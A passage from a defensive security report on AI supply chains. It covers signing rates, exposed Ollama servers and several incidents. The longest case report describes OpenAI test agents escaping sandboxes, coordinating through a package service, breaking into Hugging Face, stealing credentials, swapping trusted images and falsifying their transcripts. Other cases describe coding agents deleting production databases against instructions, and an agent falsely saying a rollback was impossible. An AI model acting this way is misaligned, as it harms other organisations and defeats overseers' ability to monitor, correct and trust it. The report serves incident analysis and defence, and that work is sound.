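| PyPI | Python packages | Discouraged, then discontinued in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Models | None | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, publishers signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits (recorded changes to a repository), and only 296 of the signatures were valid. Even a valid signature covered only one change, not the finished model. The count predates the OpenSSF standard for signing whole models, and there does not seem to be a newer count. NVIDIA now signs the models it hosts, but that does not show how many users check the signatures.

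Schorlemmer and colleagues also found that news of large attacks on software suppliers, such as SolarWinds in 2020, had no discernible effect on signing rates, whereas changes in a platform's own policy did. This was not a controlled experiment, and Java developers may differ from people who publish models. But such differences alone can't easily explain the gap between 97% and 1%.

Voluntary signing is uncommon in ordinary software too. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on 33% of 869,437 commits in popular projects. Without bots and changes made on GitHub's website, which GitHub signs automatically, the rate was 9.65%. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits. The rate depends on what researchers count, but all three studies found that most people do not sign unless a platform requires it or does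 it for them.

A signature on the original weights may also not cover the file that people run. Many users download a quantized model, a copy with its weights rounded to fewer bits so that it fits on a smaller machine. Someone other than the original publisher usually makes this copy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of such files in one common format in August 2026. Two contained no suitable file, and none of the other 198 recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the rounding and check that it produced the same file.

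This result is partly due to the file format, which has no field for the settings of the software that did the rounding. The copies are often reproducible. After Liu and Tsai worked out the missing details for four repositories, they recreated seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. If the example company needs a smaller copy, it would do better to make one from the signed original, record the settings and sign the result.

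Bills of materials have gaps as well. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports an average completeness score of 54 out of 100 for bills generated with a standard tool for 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The average is inflated because every bill earned full marks for basic structure, such as having a serial number. Documentation of the model itself, including its data and limitations, earned about 20% of the available marks. About 39% of the bills named a dataset, and only 211 contained a meaningful description.

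*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 7.1% of models in a wider sample of 1.9 million declared their training datasets. The lower figure is unsurprising because this sample included models that almost nobody downloads. Most models in both samples did not declare their training data.

### AI servers open to the internet

Ollama is a popular program for running language models on one's own machines. Its API has no built-in login, and the usual setup for its official Docker image accepts connections from other machines. Unless a firewall blocks them, outsiders can use, copy, create or delete models. If the example company ran its assistant this way, an intruder could replace the assistant without a password or access to the registry.

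Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the whole IPv4 address space every day from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026, except for three days lost to technical failures. The number of addresses with an open Ollama server rose from 10,473 on the first day to 16,059 on the last, with a peak of 16,821 in April 2025. Over the year, 152,137 different addresses responded, 26% of them on only one day.

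Xu and colleagues cite industry scans that reported more than 175,000 exposed servers, about ten times their own highest daily count. A total collected over a long period will be much larger than the number exposed at any moment, and it may count the same server several times because cloud providers reassign addresses. The daily count is therefore a better measure of current risk.

The scans also show that operators rarely update these servers. For each of five known vulnerabilities, Xu and colleagues followed the addresses that were running an affected version when the fix came out or, for older flaws, when they began recording versions. By the end of the year, between 0.4% and 2.9% of these addresses were running a fixed version, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. The overall share of outdated servers still fell for four of the five flaws, mainly because new servers arrived with newer software,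 so the drop could be mistaken for patching.

An old version number in a scan does not prove that an attack would work, and an address does not reveal who runs the server. Servers behind a firewall do not respond, so nobody can calculate from these data what share of AI servers is exposed. Other companies have also found open Ollama servers, but the findings on how long they stay open and how rarely operators update them come only from this study.

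Ten cloud and hosting companies account for 47% of the observations. Xu and colleagues therefore propose that these companies warn their customers and help change the default settings. The signing data support this approach, since signing rates changed with a platform's rules and not with news of attacks.

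## Case report: the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face and OpenAI

Incident reports can show what an intruder does after getting in, which a scan for exposed servers does not. The most detailed recent ones describe how OpenAI's agents left a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face.

The victim, the company responsible and an outside team have all published accounts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before anyone had established whose agents were involved. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on six days' work on OpenAI's premises. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They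 were not paid, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check it.

### From a missing file to Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text, the flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its models have when customers use them, to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. They installed software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted itself and that could fetch packages from the internet.

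The first signs came during training on 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory, a package service, asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and left their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May agents were using Artifactory to reach the internet, and on 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over it. Agent activity became so heavy that the service failed late on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also cleared the message board, and resumed its tests on 7 July.

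The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, but just after midnight on 8 July agents got back onto the internet by a different route. They also set up a new message board. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and report that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased research model powered most of the attack, and the public model GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part.

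Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, conclude that most wanted to find out how the test was scored. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have improved the agents' scores.

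On 9 July the agents took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a login, and used it as a base. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. On 11 July the agents uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face machine reveal its secrets when it processed the file. Less than twelve hours later they were running commands on Hugging Face's production workers, the machines that process uploaded datasets.

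The agents' code eventually ran on 41 workers. The agents obtained administrator-level access to one cluster (a group of machines that work together) and a privileged foothold in a second. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, databases, private network and staff messaging. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seem to relate to the tests.

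Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals:

| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Escape from the sandbox and setting up a base |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entry into Hugging Face's clusters |
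| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, and cleaning up |

More than a quarter of the actions therefore came before the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems, and two thirds came at the weekend.

### Governance

OpenAI's rules on what software could run in its tests failed at the package service. From 9 July, an agent exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory's cache to store its container image under the name of a trusted one. A machine that requested the trusted image by name could then have received and run the agent's image. The agent was trying to get its image to run on the machine it had to attack, which would have made its task easy.

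OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any other workload fetched or ran the false image. It does not attribute this to a security control. Apparently no machine happened to request the image while the false copy was in the cache. Fetching images by hash instead of by name, as described earlier for models, would probably have made the swap harmless.

Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or applications, and verified that its container images and published packages were clean. It did not explain in its disclosure how it checked. If the example company had recorded its model's hash in June, it could check for itself whether the model had changed by comparing that hash with the hash of the file on the site in August.

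The agents reached Hugging Face's source code. On 13 July they changed a private repository and opened a draft proposal to merge the change, which triggered an automated build. Nobody merged the change, and it reached no release. But the build ran the agents' code, so requiring a person to approve every release does not protect the machines that prepare it. The example company should give its build and training machines as few credentials as possible, even if two people approve everything that leaves those machines.

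The agents entered through a gap in data governance. A dataset's configuration could run code on Hugging Face's workers, much as an unsafe model file can, so anyone who could upload a dataset could try to run programs there. Companies that sign and scan their models often handle datasets less carefully. The example company should open outside datasets in a sandbox that holds no secrets.

### Credentials

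The 14 user credentials gave the agents accounts with write access to the platform. The credentials were in a public dataset, so the agents did not have to break into anything to get them. In May, agents in an unrelated training run had already found and used six other public Hugging Face credentials.

These credentials gave the agents their initial access, but they probably mattered less than the credentials the agents then found on the workers. Anyone can open a Hugging Face account, so a patient intruder could have uploaded the malicious dataset from a new one. One worker's identity led to a secret for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, and that secret revealed about 54 clusters and other destinations. The agents gained administrator or machine-level access in several clusters less than 13 hours after their first command on one worker.

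Narrow permissions worked where they existed. A GPT-5.6 agent obtained one worker machine's temporary credentials, and the cluster let it read information about that machine but refused its requests for secrets and wider listings. Zero trust requires such limits, but other credentials on the same platform evidently lacked them.

OpenAI had made a similar mistake by giving many research workloads the same Artifactory credential. The agents used it to write to the message board without exploiting any flaw, and on 26 June they used it to gain administrator rights. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but the rebuilt service still accepted some requests without a credential, and the agents used these to create the second message board.

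The agents also kept finding useful material that other agents had left behind. On 13 July they stole the key that Artifactory uses to sign access tokens. Six days later, agents running on another unreleased model found the key material in a part of the cache that anyone could read, and used it to create a new administrator token. Deleting the false accounts would not have stopped them, because anyone with the key could create more. After an intrusion, the example company would have to replace its signing keys as well as its passwords, and re-sign the models it still trusts.

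### Monitoring

OpenAI had three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The alert that led it to stop the tests came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion there had ended:

| Date | What staff or software noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
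| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan for open network services | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the Artifactory outage, and staff found an unauthorised administrator account | Rebuilt the service and resumed testing two days later |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual requests from Artifactory's accounts | Began stopping the tests the same day |

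The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. The responders investigated it properly, traced the scan to ExploitGym, and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. They then let the test continue. OpenAI does not explain this decision, though staff may have reasoned that agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. The responders lacked a rule for what to do when a test of hacking skills affects real systems, so a better detector would not have helped.

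Information also did not reach the leaders responsible for the response. On 5 July, they did not know about the message board, although colleagues had described one in June and another team had seen it in May. The leaders treated the problem as a broken package service and fixed the service.

OpenAI's response on 19 July was much better, but staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, more than five hours after the alert at 12:03. In the meantime, the agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud store, took full control of an underlying machine and created another administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these, but an intruder who controls the sensors could evade later alerts.

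Even then, OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked another company. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, citing Reuters, reports that Hugging Face had by then gone to the FBI. OpenAI realised its agents were responsible on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

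Hugging Face's monitoring did better. It uses a language model to sort security alerts, and the intrusion came to light when the system linked several signals, as in the joined method that Canale tested. This is one success for that approach against a real intrusion rather than a planted one. But Hugging Face does not report how many false alarms its system raises, or when the first signal appeared. The agents were active in its production systems for about 58 hours, from early Saturday until Monday afternoon. One of its later changes was to make sure that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend slowed the response.

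### OpenAI's test in hindsight

OpenAI has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning, for signs of cheating or sabotage, but they did not run on these tests. OpenAI claims in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current system would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

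This is plausible, because the agents described what they were doing quite openly, and some even wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour, so testing the monitor on the same incident is not a fair test. A fair test would use incidents that played no part in the tuning.

OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. It launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests and asked all of them to break into software, so a monitor has to distinguish permitted hacking from forbidden hacking. A monitor that flagged every agent that wrote about exploiting a server would have caught the attack, but it would have raised too many false alarms to be useful.

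The claim also assumes that paging someone would have led to action. The alert of 27 June reached people who understood it, but the test continued. Agents also may not always reason so openly. Many agents in this case tried to falsify their own records because they thought a scorer would read them, and models that learn to expect monitoring might leave less evidence in their records.

No outsider has publicly tested the claim, because OpenAI's remedies were outside the scope of METR's investigation. The company's other retrospective results are also untested by outsiders. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround its public products cut the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are a good reason to run such safeguards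 during tests, but they do not show how well the safeguards would work in the next incident.

### Records

Nearly everything known about the intrusion comes from logs. Hugging Face matched records from its own platform with logs the agents had left on the outside base, so it could tell which command had produced which effect. Its staff had retrieved the agents' logs while fighting the intrusion. The agents had split and encrypted many of their programs, and an open language model, GLM-5.2, helped decipher most of them.

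Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this work, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack code. It then used an open model on its own machines, which avoided the blocks and kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face estimates that the models did in hours what would usually take days. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, advises companies to test such a fallback model before they need it (Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA CISO Community Releases Emergency Guidance*). The example company already runs an open model, so it could try this at little cost.

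Neither OpenAI's technical report nor Hugging Face's disclosure describes logs kept in immutable storage or tamper-evident form. OpenAI did preserve the storage of the compromised Artifactory service on 5 July, before the rebuild. Otherwise, the evidence seems to have survived because the agents did not destroy it. They had full control of some of Hugging Face's machines and could presumably have deleted any logs on them. Neither company controlled the outside base from which logs were retrieved, and the agents could have wiped those logs at any time.

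The 17,600 actions are therefore the ones that Hugging Face could recover, and the true number may be higher. The two companies' accounts also differ in places. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, citing Hugging Face's timeline, says the agents first ran a command with full privileges on the outside base at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first code execution on what seems to be the same system to 08:30. This gap of four and a half hours does not change the overall account, but a tamper-evident log with its fingerprints recorded elsewhere could have narrowed it.

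A security firm's records provide a small check from outside both companies. The agents stored some of their material in public Hugging Face repositories, and the firm's automated monitoring happened to copy two of these. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports 544 files and other objects, of which the researchers retrieved 510. They cover only about eight and a half hours of 11 and 12 July, but include the agents' tools, commands and stolen files.

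In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified tool calls, so the transcript showed a different command from the one the agent ran. All the cases the researchers saw were small. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI keeps a second record that the agents could not reach, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this. The example company should record what its assistant does on the machine that carries out the commands, and not rely on the assistant's own transcript.

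Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to use AI agents to read much of the material, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. They also warn that a small fraction of the relevant activity is missing from their data. Their counts of 1,200 and 700 agents are estimates, though they had far better access than any other outsider.

### Recovery

Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which draws on a post-mortem that the Cloud Security Alliance published with Hugging Face's help, reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. The agents had scattered code from the hacking tests across the machines, and staff struggled to tell it from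 a real rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence), so they rebuilt wherever they had any doubt.

Rebuilding machines on suspicion is practical only if a company has clean images ready and can trust them. The Cloud Security Alliance lists "immutable infrastructure" and the mass replacement of credentials among the measures that worked. With immutable infrastructure, staff replace a running machine with a fresh copy instead of repairing it. This differs from immutable storage, but the two complement each other because the images also need protection from the intruder.

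OpenAI's first recovery, on 5 and 6 July, failed because it blocked only the flaw OpenAI knew about, and the agents found others in the same product. As Megas and colleagues warned about models, returning to a clean copy does not help if the copy has the same kind of weakness. In the second recovery, from 19 July, staff disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and started to rebuild the whole compromised cluster along with its database and storage. They eventually removed Artifactory from that research environment.

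OpenAI also had to contain the model. By 23 July, it reported that it had shut down every workload using that family of research models and locked down the weights. On 29 July it found another checkpoint from the same family still in use. It had overlooked this copy for six days while urgently trying to shut the model down, and a complete model registry should have listed it. OpenAI later moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began to change the encryption keys.

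The case provides almost no evidence about locked backups. The agents copied data and stole credentials, but neither company reports losing data and having to restore it. OpenAI does not say whether it used backups when it rebuilt the database.

### What the companies changed

| Area | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Way in or out | Closed the paths by which a dataset could run code | Cut outbound connections from research machines |
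| Isolation | Stricter rules on what may start in its clusters | Virtual machines for risky code, with two separate layers of network limits |
| Credentials | Replaced the affected ones and began a wider replacement | Removed the shared package credential from new workloads |
| Monitoring | Alerts that reach a responder within minutes, on any day | Chain-of-thought monitoring of training and tests in which its strongest models use tools |
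| Response | Review of procedures with outside specialists | A duty to pause if staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes |

OpenAI's new 30-minute rule requires staff to pause a test 30 minutes after one of the most severe alerts unless they have established that the alert is false. Nothing obliged staff to stop the test on 27 June, so they could let it run. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

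OpenAI is still building some of its other measures, including a tool that can stop every test of a given type across the company and an automatic shutdown for when nobody answers a page. It also plans to have its own models attack its research systems continuously, so that staff learn of new gaps before another agent finds them. It paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) was still on hold in late August.

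OpenAI concludes that other companies' controls must overlap and be independent of one another. In its own set-up, Artifactory supplied the agents' software, had a connection to the internet, stored the trusted images and accepted files from every agent. When the agents compromised it, they gained internet access, a place to exchange files and a way to replace trusted images. The single administrator account in the example company had the same effect, but a package service is easier to overlook because it looks like routine infrastructure.

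OpenAI is also changing how it trains models, for example by rewarding them for stopping when a task is broken or impossible. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The example company cannot retrain the original model this way, but it can make sure that its assistant can report failure and that nobody penalizes it for doing so.

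### How far one case generalises

The incident shows that current agents can cooperate over days, find unknown flaws and break into a well-staffed company, but not how often they would do so. OpenAI had removed safeguards, set some tasks that may have been impossible, and given the agents far more computing effort than its customers can buy. The main model was an unusually persistent prototype. A staff assistant that answers questions about contracts works under very different conditions. However, criminals can set up persistent agents on purpose, and OpenAI expects them to.

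A single case also cannot show how much a control helps. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with model-based triage, but nobody knows whether a simpler system would have caught it sooner. The reports name few controls that worked, because investigators follow the intruder's path.

Anthropic's disclosure, nine days after OpenAI's first announcement, gives some idea of how often such intrusions happen. Prompted by the OpenAI case, the company searched 141,006 of its own test runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, about one in 23,500, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations, three in total. The count depends on Anthropic's own search, and most of the runs were hacking tests, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

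The causes were different. Claude reached the internet without exploiting an unknown flaw, because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The test machines had a live internet connection, although Claude had been told they had none. In four of the runs, a fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude attacked the real one with simple methods and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the sixth, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic regards these cases mainly as operational failures. Checking the network before the tests began could have prevented them.

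The Anthropic incidents also suggest that Hugging Face's detection was better than average. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic's own transcripts had recorded the earliest incidents in April, but nobody found them until the review in late July. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* points out that the party that caused such an intrusion may hold the record of it, and may not look at that record without an outside prompt. A company that wants to know whether somebody else's agent has been in its systems therefore needs its own logs and someone who reads them.

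## Case reports: deleted data, ransomed storage and malicious packages

Several smaller incidents from 2025 and 2026 are more useful than the July 2026 intrusion for judging backups, because their victims lost data or came close to it.

### Coding agents that deleted live databases

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from Replit, a company whose tools build and run applications. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the live system was supposed to change, the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The freeze was apparently an instruction to the agent and not a limit on its permissions, since Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted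 production data.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, according to the posts that LatestLY reproduces. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already said that rollbacks cover database changes.

A retention lock would not have changed the outcome, because the older versions survived without one. It would have made the agent's statement easier to dismiss, since an agent cannot delete locked copies. With or without a lock, the example company should check the storage directly after an incident instead of asking the agent what is left.

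Replit has since given each application separate development and production databases (Digital Watch, *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*), and developers move changes into production by hand. Users can also restore a production database to an earlier point in time, up to 7 days back on one plan and 28 days on the more advanced plans (Replit, *Data recovery*).

The second case did more damage. On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while the data was still missing. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the hosting company Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after Railway had recovered the data.

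The two accounts agree on the deletion itself. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Nobody had asked it to do this. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one request to Railway's API. Crane puts the time at nine seconds.

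Crane and Abdelwahab differ on the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the database, so they were deleted with it, and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab says the request also triggered a deletion that made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway keeps off-site copies of every customer's data for disaster recovery. On Saturday morning people came to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had restored the database, apparently in full, by 27 April. A usable copy had therefore survived, contrary to early reports that the agent had destroyed all the backups, but Railway doesn't specify which copy it used.

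They also differ on the token. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and complained that every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the broadest scope, but concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice clear. Both have a point. Railway's workspace and project tokens are limited in where they work, so a token for the staging environment alone would presumably have failed against a production volume. But they don't seem to be limited in what they can do there, so a production token meant for domains might still have been able to delete the database.

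Crane published a "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The confession is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question. It does support Crane's more important observation that the agent's instructions included these rules but did not stop it. In both the Replit and PocketOS cases, people relied on written instructions where they needed a permission check.

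PocketOS was also lucky. Another customer had lost a database volume eleven days earlier, and a Railway employee told them in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but its API did not. After the PocketOS case, Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour delay to the API, and it now also delays the deletion of backups.

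A retention lock would have protected a nightly export of the PocketOS database. It would not have kept the service running, because a database that changes with every booking can't be locked. With a locked export in a separate account, Crane could have restored the previous night's copy on Friday evening without waiting for Railway, and lost at most a day of bookings.

Railway's 48-hour delay gives some of the same protection, but it has two gaps. If an agent deletes a volume at 18:00 on a Friday and nobody notices, the deletion becomes final on Sunday evening, before the staff return. The delay also applies only to deletion, so if an agent overwrote every booking with blanks, the bookings could be recovered only from an older copy.

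### Cloud storage held to ransom

*Abusing AWS Native Services*, published by the security company Halcyon in January 2025, describes a ransomware campaign that needed no malicious software on the victim's machines. According to the company, a group it calls Codefinger collected leaked or lost AWS access keys and looked for ones that could read and write files in Amazon S3. The group then used a built-in S3 feature that encrypts files with a key the customer supplies.

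A user of this feature sends a secret key with each file. Amazon encrypts the file, then discards the key and logs only a fingerprint, from which nobody can work out the key. Codefinger read each victim's files and wrote them back encrypted with a key that only the group held. It set a rule to delete the files after seven days and left a note with a Bitcoin address in each folder. The note warned that any change to the account's permissions would end the negotiations.

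Halcyon knew of two victims, neither of them its customer, and wrote that there was no known way to recover the data without paying. That is too strong as a general statement. The encryption cannot be reversed without the key, but CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025), a government alert, notes that victims who had switched on versioning could restore their data from the originals, which remained beside the encrypted copies.

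Whether the old versions survive depends on the bucket's settings and on what the stolen key permits. Codefinger set deletion rules, so at least some of its stolen keys allowed more than reading and writing. Such rules can also delete older versions, but S3 will not apply them to versions that are still locked.

| Setting | Stolen key can read and write files | Stolen key can also delete versions and set deletion rules |
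|---|---|---|
| No versioning | Original lost | Original lost |
| Versioning without a lock | Original survives as an older version | Original can be deleted |
| Governance-mode lock | Original survives | Original survives, unless the key also has the bypass permission |
| Compliance-mode lock | Original survives until the lock ends | Original survives until the lock ends |
| Lock that has expired | Original survives as an older version | Original can be deleted |

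The last row is easy to overlook. A bucket's default lock runs from the day someone uploads a file, not from when it was last used. If the example company uploads the weights of version 7 in January with a 30-day lock, the weights have no lock in March, even if the assistant still runs on them. Files that rarely change, such as training sets and approved models, are the most likely to lose their locks while still in use. The company has to extend the locks for as long as it needs the files, or use the kind of hold described earlier.

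A short lock is enough against this type of attack if it covers a current copy, because ransomware attackers announce themselves soon after encrypting the data. Even a 14-day lock on nightly backups would have given Codefinger's victims several clean copies.

Even with locked copies, the assistant would fail at its next restart because it would fetch the newest version of its weights, which is encrypted. It would keep failing until someone pointed it back to the old version.

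AWS's *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* (2025) confirmed the attacks and reported an increase in unusual encryption activity. It stressed that the attackers had not exploited a flaw in the service. That is accurate, but the feature they used was available in every bucket by default, and few customers needed it. In April 2026, fifteen months after Halcyon's report, Amazon switched the feature off for new buckets and for existing ones in accounts that had never used it (AWS's *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026)). This is a small, practical example of security by design, since it protects customers who never read the warning. However, customers can re-enable the feature with a single request (AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ*), and so could a thief who had an administrator's key rather than an ordinary read-and-write key.

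An attack in Microsoft's cloud, Azure, comes closest to testing storage locks against a capable intruder. Microsoft (2025) reported that a criminal group it calls Storm-0501 broke into a large enterprise with several subsidiaries and moved from its office network into its cloud accounts. The cloud security company Wiz reports that the group obtained the highest administrative role, made itself an owner of all the enterprise's subscriptions, and copied out the data. The group then deleted snapshots, storage accounts and backups on a large scale.

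Resource locks and immutability settings had mixed results. Wiz lists their removal among the group's actions, so someone with owner rights could disable some of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Actor Deletes Data and Backups Post-Exfiltration on Azure* reports that where immutability policies still blocked deletion, the group turned to encryption in the cloud instead.

Even a working lock may leave data unreadable, because it stops people from changing or deleting files but may not stop an administrator from changing the files' encryption key. Tenable, another security company, advises victims to shut the intruder out, restore any deleted keys before Azure's grace period for keys ends, and take ownership of them. The example company should therefore test whether an administrator of its locked storage can also change the encryption keys, and assign those two permissions to different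 people.

### A fake model from OpenAI

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found a copy on Hugging Face under the name Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the publisher had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script.

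The script first printed fake training output. It then called a function whose name suggested that it checked the files' integrity, but the function fetched a command from a public website and ran it in a hidden window. After several more steps, a program collected saved passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and server keys, and sent them to the attackers. The attack worked only on Windows and failed silently on Linux and macOS.

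In less than 18 hours the repository reached the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated", though many reports repeated the download figure. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. Nobody has published a count of real victims. Companies therefore can't treat popularity as a sign that a model is safe.

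Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address. Their names imitated those of well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. All six dated from 24 April, 13 days before the report.

A signature check would have stopped the fake only if the company's policy required a signature from OpenAI and OpenAI had signed the real model, because the attackers could easily have signed their own repository. Requiring Safetensors would not have helped, because the malicious code was in a script beside the weights. Recording the repository's hash would not have helped either, because the script fetched its instructions from a website, so the attackers could change what it did without altering any files.

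The example company's approval check also comes too late here. It protects the serving machine, but this attack targeted the engineer's Windows laptop, and an engineer has to download a model and try it before proposing it for approval. The agencies' 2024 advice to inspect new models in a separate zone fits this case much better, because the program would have had little to steal on a machine with no saved passwords or keys. A quiet test run would not have proved the download safe, since the final program tries to detect virtual machines and avoid analysis. However, the monitoring described above would flag the kind of activity that came before it, when a script opened a hidden command window and contacted an unfamiliar site.

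### Packages with valid signatures

Four days after HiddenLayer's discovery, attackers compromised TanStack, a collection of free components for web applications. They published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the French AI company Mistral AI.

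The malicious packages carried valid signatures and valid provenance. SLSA (2026), the project that maintains a graded standard for records of how software was built, explains how this happened:

1. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code from their own copy of the project. An automated check ran the proposed code with the trusted project's privileges, before anyone had approved it.
2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of components that later builds reuse.
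3. TanStack's real release process loaded the cache, and the attackers' code ran inside it.
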